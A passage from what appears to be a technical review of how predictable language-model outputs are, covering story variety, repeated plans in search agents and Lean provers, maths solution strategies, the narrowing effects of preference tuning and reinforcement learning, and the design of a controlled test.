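5. For each feature, plot the success rate against the number of guesses, once for all outputs and once for valid stories only. Also test the base model's list on the tuned model's stories, as suggested earlier for short answers.

For a feature value with probability 0.1, the standard error of its estimated share is √(0.1 · 0.9/K), where K is the number of stories:

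| Stories | Standard error | Typical 95% range | Standard error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 points | 6.6–13.4% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7.4–12.6% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8.1–11.9% | 0.14 |

With 500 stories per model, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two such shares could easily be due to chance. The lower bound from Blocki and Liu is more conservative, with a margin of 5.5 points at 95% confidence for 500 test stories. Openings take less computation to collect than plots because the model can stop after three words, so a researcher could collect tens of thousands of them.

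### Variety and quality

As the Olmo 3 results showed, AI judges usually prefer tuned models' stories to the base model's. *NoveltyBench* combines variety and quality in one score. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and that repeats have no value to the user. Gemma 2 2B scored 4.63 out of 10 and the 27B version scored 3.77, so the smaller model's variety outweighed its lower quality. Llama 3.2 1B was the most varied model but scored only 2.81, less than the 8B version's 3.76. For users who want one answer, larger models did better.

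Verbalized Sampling can also reduce quality. In its creators' tests, the basic version lowered judged quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and more elaborate versions could raise it. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that, in a later test on newer models, the judge's score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The models in that test were told to sample from the tails of their distributions, which probably made the trade-off between quality and diversity steeper.

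These quality scores come from automated judges, which are unreliable for fiction. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which the best off-the-shelf judge agreed with human preferences on only 73% of pairs of creative texts. It also cites a study in which experts said about 91% of the most unusual phrasings were not creative. So if tuning makes a model's plots easier to guess, human readers who see several stories from each model are the best judges of whether the improvement in each story is worth the repetition.

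## Plans: first steps, strategies and repeated attempts

A plan is a sequence of decisions, such as what to search for first, which result to open and when to stop. Two runs that follow the same plan rarely use the same words, so a guesser has to name the decisions or the overall strategy. Repeated plans matter most on hard tasks, where someone runs a model several times hoping that one attempt succeeds.

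### How preferences add up over several steps

The chain rule gives the probability of a plan with decisions d₁ to d_T:

p(plan) = p(d₁) · p(d₂ | d₁) · … · p(d_T | d₁, …, d_{T−1})

Suppose a plan has five decisions, and the model takes the most likely option with probability 0.8 each time. The plan made up of the five most likely options has probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 1.6 bits. If tuning raises the probability of each of these options to 0.95, the probability of that plan rises to 0.77, or 0.4 bits. Each decision loses only a quarter of a bit, but a single guess at the whole plan now succeeds about three times in four instead of one time in three.

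In this example, the favourites form the most likely plan, because every other plan includes a step with a probability of 0.2 or less. When later choices depend on earlier ones, picking the favourite at each step can miss the most likely plan, just as greedy decoding can miss the most probable string. The greedy plan therefore gives only an upper bound on min-entropy.

The Shannon entropy of a whole plan is the sum of the entropies of its steps, if each step's entropy is averaged over the situations the model reaches. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) use this rule for complete board games in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*. Min-entropy has no such rule for steps that depend on one another.

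Repeating a plan also limits what extra attempts can achieve. *PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, gives a formula for this. If K attempts all follow one approach, which works with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. When q is zero, more attempts never help. If the attempts follow different approaches, the probability is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K), so one workable approach is enough to give some chance of success. Variety can also lower the chance of success. If the favourite approach works half the time and three others each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 94% when all four use the favourite and 64% when each uses a different approach.

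### Search agents that open with the same query

Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, studied agents that answer a question by searching, reading the results and searching again. They tested three Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models, with four separate attempts per question at a temperature of 1.

Their main measure compares the first queries of the four attempts. For each pair of queries, they divide the number of words that appear in only one query by the number of distinct words in the two combined, then average over the pairs. Two ten-word queries that share nine words have a distance of 2/11, or 0.18. Qwen3-8B's first queries typically had a distance of about 0.2. A second measure is the overlap between the documents that the attempts retrieved.

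Both measures were related to pass@4. On GAIA, a set of 103 questions for AI assistants, the questions that Qwen3-8B failed in all four attempts tended to have low query distance and high document overlap. One question asked for the number of a NASA award. In all four attempts, the model began with almost the same query, found the same wrong award and ran out of searches.

This link alone doesn't show that similar queries cause failure, because a hard question could lead to both. The researchers therefore changed the first queries. They had the model write 16 candidate queries in one reply, picked the four that differed most and started one attempt from each, which raised the typical distance to about 0.85. The table shows average pass@4 on five sets of questions that require several facts:

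| Model | Independent first queries | Varied first queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.0% | 50.2% |

The gain seems to come from the variety of the queries and not just from writing a list. On GAIA, four queries picked at random from the 16 gave Qwen3-8B a pass@4 of 27.2%, close to the 26.0% for independent queries. The four most different queries gave 34.0% in that comparison, though the same method scored 30.2% in the paper's main results. Varying the later queries too brought no further gain, and raising the temperature helped less than varying the first query.

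Readers can't convert these distances into guesses. Almost every query is a different string, so a guessing metric would need a looser rule, such as counting two queries as the same if they retrieve the same documents. The success rate of one guess would then be the share of runs whose first query retrieves the most common set of documents.

### Proofs that begin the same way

The first step also matters in formal proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs that software can check, and a Lean proof is largely a series of commands called tactics. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on the 244 theorems of a standard benchmark. Some runs sampled proofs independently. Others followed a fixed schedule of 15 "proof skeletons", nearly all of which supplied the first tactic, and added written hints in later attempts.

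| Attempts per theorem | Solved by independent sampling | Solved with skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

Going from 32 to 64 independent samples solved none of the 202 remaining theorems. Each theorem got 32 more attempts, and all 6,464 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the average chance of success per attempt was below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. However, the comparison comes from a single run. Burton repeated only the 16-attempt comparison, where skeletons solved 12.3 more theorems on average over three runs.

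The chain rule shows how a proof can be within a model's ability but almost never appear. Suppose a model picks the right opening once in 1,000 attempts and then completes the proof one time in five. It has only about a 1% chance of finding the proof in 64 attempts. Supplying the opening raises the chance to 20% on each attempt. Changing the prompt in other ways didn't have this effect. With 16 attempts, the model solved 38 theorems when the instructions were rephrased, the same as with ordinary sampling, and only 25 when irrelevant comments were added.

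Burton also measured the openings directly by recording the first tactic in every independent attempt. For the median theorem, the Shannon entropy of the first tactics was 0.27 bits, so the most common one must account for at least 95% of the attempts. A single guess at the first tactic would therefore nearly always be right.

For 120 theorems (49%), every attempt began with the same tactic. That share may be too high because sampling stopped once a proof worked. The totals imply that the 42 solved theorems averaged only five or six attempts, which left little chance for a different first tactic to appear. Even if all 42 are among the 120, 78 of the 202 unsolved theorems (39%) had the same first tactic in all 64 attempts.

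Burton attributes the repetition to reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this is weak. The base version of the prover solved no theorems, so nobody can compare the variety of its proofs with that of the tuned version. DeepSeek also published a version of this prover after SFT alone, which would have been a better comparison. Goedel-Prover, a different model trained only with SFT, also solved no more theorems with 32 samples than with 16. With skeletons, it solved 10 fewer theorems on average. Without them, it solved far more theorems than DeepSeek's prover, and Burton accepts that this could explain why skeletons didn't help.

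### Strategies for maths problems

For a maths problem, the plan can be the main idea of the solution. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. They grouped together solutions that relied on the same decisive step, even if the algebra differed. One problem is to find how many towers of eight cubes someone can build from nine coloured cubes. Counting the arrangements of all nine cubes and ignoring the last one is one strategy, and treating each possible leftover colour as a separate case is another.

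The 80 problems had 217 human strategies in total. When pairs of people independently labelled solutions to 30 of the problems, they agreed 93.3% of the time. Two language models then labelled the strategies in the tested models' answers, and people settled the 184 disagreements among 924 labels. Where the two models agreed on a strategy, human checkers gave the same label 84.7% of the time.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with an ordinary prompt each model solved at least 95% of the problems. When asked for several different strategies, individual models found between 46% (Claude) and 69% (Gemini) of the human ones. Together the models found 81%, plus 50 valid strategies missing from the human collection. The human solutions come from many authors, which puts a single model at a disadvantage in this comparison.

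When the researchers repeated the request twice on 20 of the problems, the number of distinct strategies grew from 144 to 167 and then to 177. The 20 problems have only 55 human strategies, so these totals appear to count a strategy once for each model that found it.

The slowing growth resembles a shrinking missing mass. If the repeats listed about as many strategies as the first run, about 16% of the strategies in the first repeat and 7% of those in the second were new. Unseen strategies therefore make up a small part of these models' responses to this prompt. We can't tell from this how many remain, because a small missing mass can be spread over many rare strategies. After three runs, the best model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies.

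The strategies in one reply aren't independent draws, because the prompt asked for different ones, so the counts can't show which strategy a model would choose first or how often it would choose each one. The researchers also collected one ordinary solution per problem from each model, but measuring the success rate of a guess would require many more solutions to each problem.

### Asking for different approaches

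Models can often produce alternatives that they rarely choose on their own. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) compares independent sampling with two methods that plan first. One adapts Verbalized Sampling by having the model list several approaches with their probabilities. The other, called GROOT, has the model write out a tree of possible decisions and choose paths that split at some point. In both methods, the model then writes a full solution for each approach in a separate reply.

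The researchers tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 contest programming problems that it had solved in at most two of 64 attempts. With four new attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 problems, while independent sampling solved 42 at the normal temperature and 60 at a temperature of 1.5. The researchers estimate that independent sampling at the higher temperature would need about 26 attempts per problem to match GROOT. This estimate assumes that solved problems accumulate at a constant rate, but the rate falls as the easier ones run out. Their counts of 60 problems solved with four attempts and 379 with 64 suggest that fewer than about 22 attempts would be enough.

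The second task was to plan about the next 200 words of a story. A plan scored well if it made the real next passage easier for a model to predict. With 16 plans per passage, GROOT found a plan that reduced perplexity by at least 15% for 286 of 6,295 passages, compared with 156 for independent sampling.

The team also trained copies of the model on the programming solutions. On hard problems from two other benchmarks, pass@64 was 5.2% before training and stayed there after training on correct independent samples. It rose to 15.5% with GROOT's correct solutions and 17.5% with those from Verbalized Sampling. Training on only the incorrect solutions from these methods still raised it to 12.8% and 14.8%, respectively. However, success on the first attempt also rose, from 0.2% to between 1.4% and 1.8%, so greater variety can't account for the whole gain. The published results count solved problems.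 They don't measure how many different strategies the model used or how easy its plans are to guess.

### Comparisons before and after tuning

These four studies show that tuned models often repeat plans, but none includes a usable base model, so they don't show that preference tuning caused the repetition. A few other studies from 2026 come closer to testing this.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, measured agents' plans before and after DPO. The agents moved objects in a grid world, solved puzzles with changeable rules and shopped in a simulated online store. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful attempts, then used DPO to favour actions that led to success over those that led to failure. They grouped successful attempts by strategy and divided the number of strategies by the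 number of attempts:

| Stage | Success rate | Different successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the tasks | 24% | 0.13 |
| After SFT | 66% | 0.36 |
| After DPO | 68% | 0.31 |

DPO reduced the number of successful strategies by about 14% while slightly improving the success rate. But in a second setup, where one model learned four grid-world tasks together, the number of strategies per attempt rose from 0.41 to 0.43. The preferences came from success on the task, not from human ratings, and the starting model appears to have had general tuning already. SFT raised the number of strategies mainly because the original model rarely succeeded.

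Sha and colleagues address a related problem, which is how much narrowing greater accuracy requires. They trained Qwen3-8B to play four variants of noughts and crosses. If a position has n legal moves, of which k are best, a player who chooses a best move with probability a can have an entropy of at most

h(a) + a · lg k + (1 − a) · lg(n − k)

Here h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability a. With six legal moves and two best ones, the limit is 2.5 bits for a player who picks a best move half the time and 1 bit for a perfect player. SFT on a single best move per position pushed the model's entropy well below this limit, often before the model played accurately. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety.

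Part of the gap comes from sample size, because the team drew only eight moves per position. Eight draws from six equally likely moves give an average plug-in entropy of about 2.0 bits, below the true value of 2.6. This bias can't explain the models whose entropy fell almost to zero, so the narrowing from SFT looks real. The study doesn't test preference tuning.

#### Reinforcement learning from a true base model

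*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to write database queries, using reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. It defined a strategy by the structure of the query and drew 128 queries per question. Four existing training methods roughly doubled the base model's single-attempt accuracy of 25%. But on questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies, the trained models reproduced only 34 to 39% of those strategies.

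Some of this loss would occur without any training. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a new set of 128 samples. Sampling can't explain all of the loss, though, because a fifth method, which kept training the model on a varied set of its earlier solutions, retained 62%. Perfect training with pass/fail rewards and a KL penalty would leave the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, so the extra loss must come from how these methods work in practice. The trained models also sometimes settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used, and in those cases a guess list in the base model's order would work poorly.

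*DyJR* (2026) reports a similar result for maths. In a test of 50 problems with 16 answers each, Qwen3-4B-Base used at least two identifiable strategies on 78% of problems, compared with 12% after a common form of reinforcement learning. After that training, one guess at the strategy would therefore match every classifiable answer in the sample on most problems. However, the judge grouped each model's answers separately, so it may have drawn finer distinctions for one model than for the other. The counts also include strategies that led to wrong answers.

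### Research ideas

Research ideas are harder to compare because their quality can't be tested quickly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares hypotheses from 12 models and finds that those from different companies' models were nearly as similar as those from a single model. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares three research agents and finds the widest range of research directions in the one that uses Verbalized Sampling. Neither comparison includes a base model, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to compare a model's research ideas before and after preference tuning.

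### What a controlled test would need

A test of whether preference tuning makes plans easier to guess could work as follows:

1. Use versions of one model from before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) does this for ordinary questions with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Ten answers formed an average of 9.3 groups for the base model, 8.6 after SFT and 8.0 after DPO, although the grouping relied on shared words.
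2. Give every version the same plain-text prompt, with a few worked examples so that the base model can attempt the task. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) points out that an ordinary comparison of base and tuned models also changes their ability and the format of the prompt.
3. Train another copy of the SFT model on the preferred plans alone, for the same number of steps as the preference tuning. Any difference between the two would then come from the preferences, not from extra practice on good plans.
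4. Pool the plans from all versions and sort them without showing the judge which version wrote each one. Report the share of valid plans separately.
5. Compare equal numbers of successful plans for each problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per model on 441 maths problems and averaging over 10,000 random draws. This leaves out problems that either model rarely solves, so the result may not apply to the hardest ones.
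6. Make a guess list from half of the runs and test it on the other half. Then test the base model's list on the tuned model's plans.

First steps take the least computation to test, because each run can stop after one query or one tactic. With 100 tasks and 40 runs per task, half of the runs would give 2,000 test outputs for each version. Blocki and Liu's lower bound on the average success rate would then have a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. To test later steps, a researcher could save a partly finished plan and continue it many times, much as *BODHI* (2026) does with 128 continuations from each of 200 branching points.
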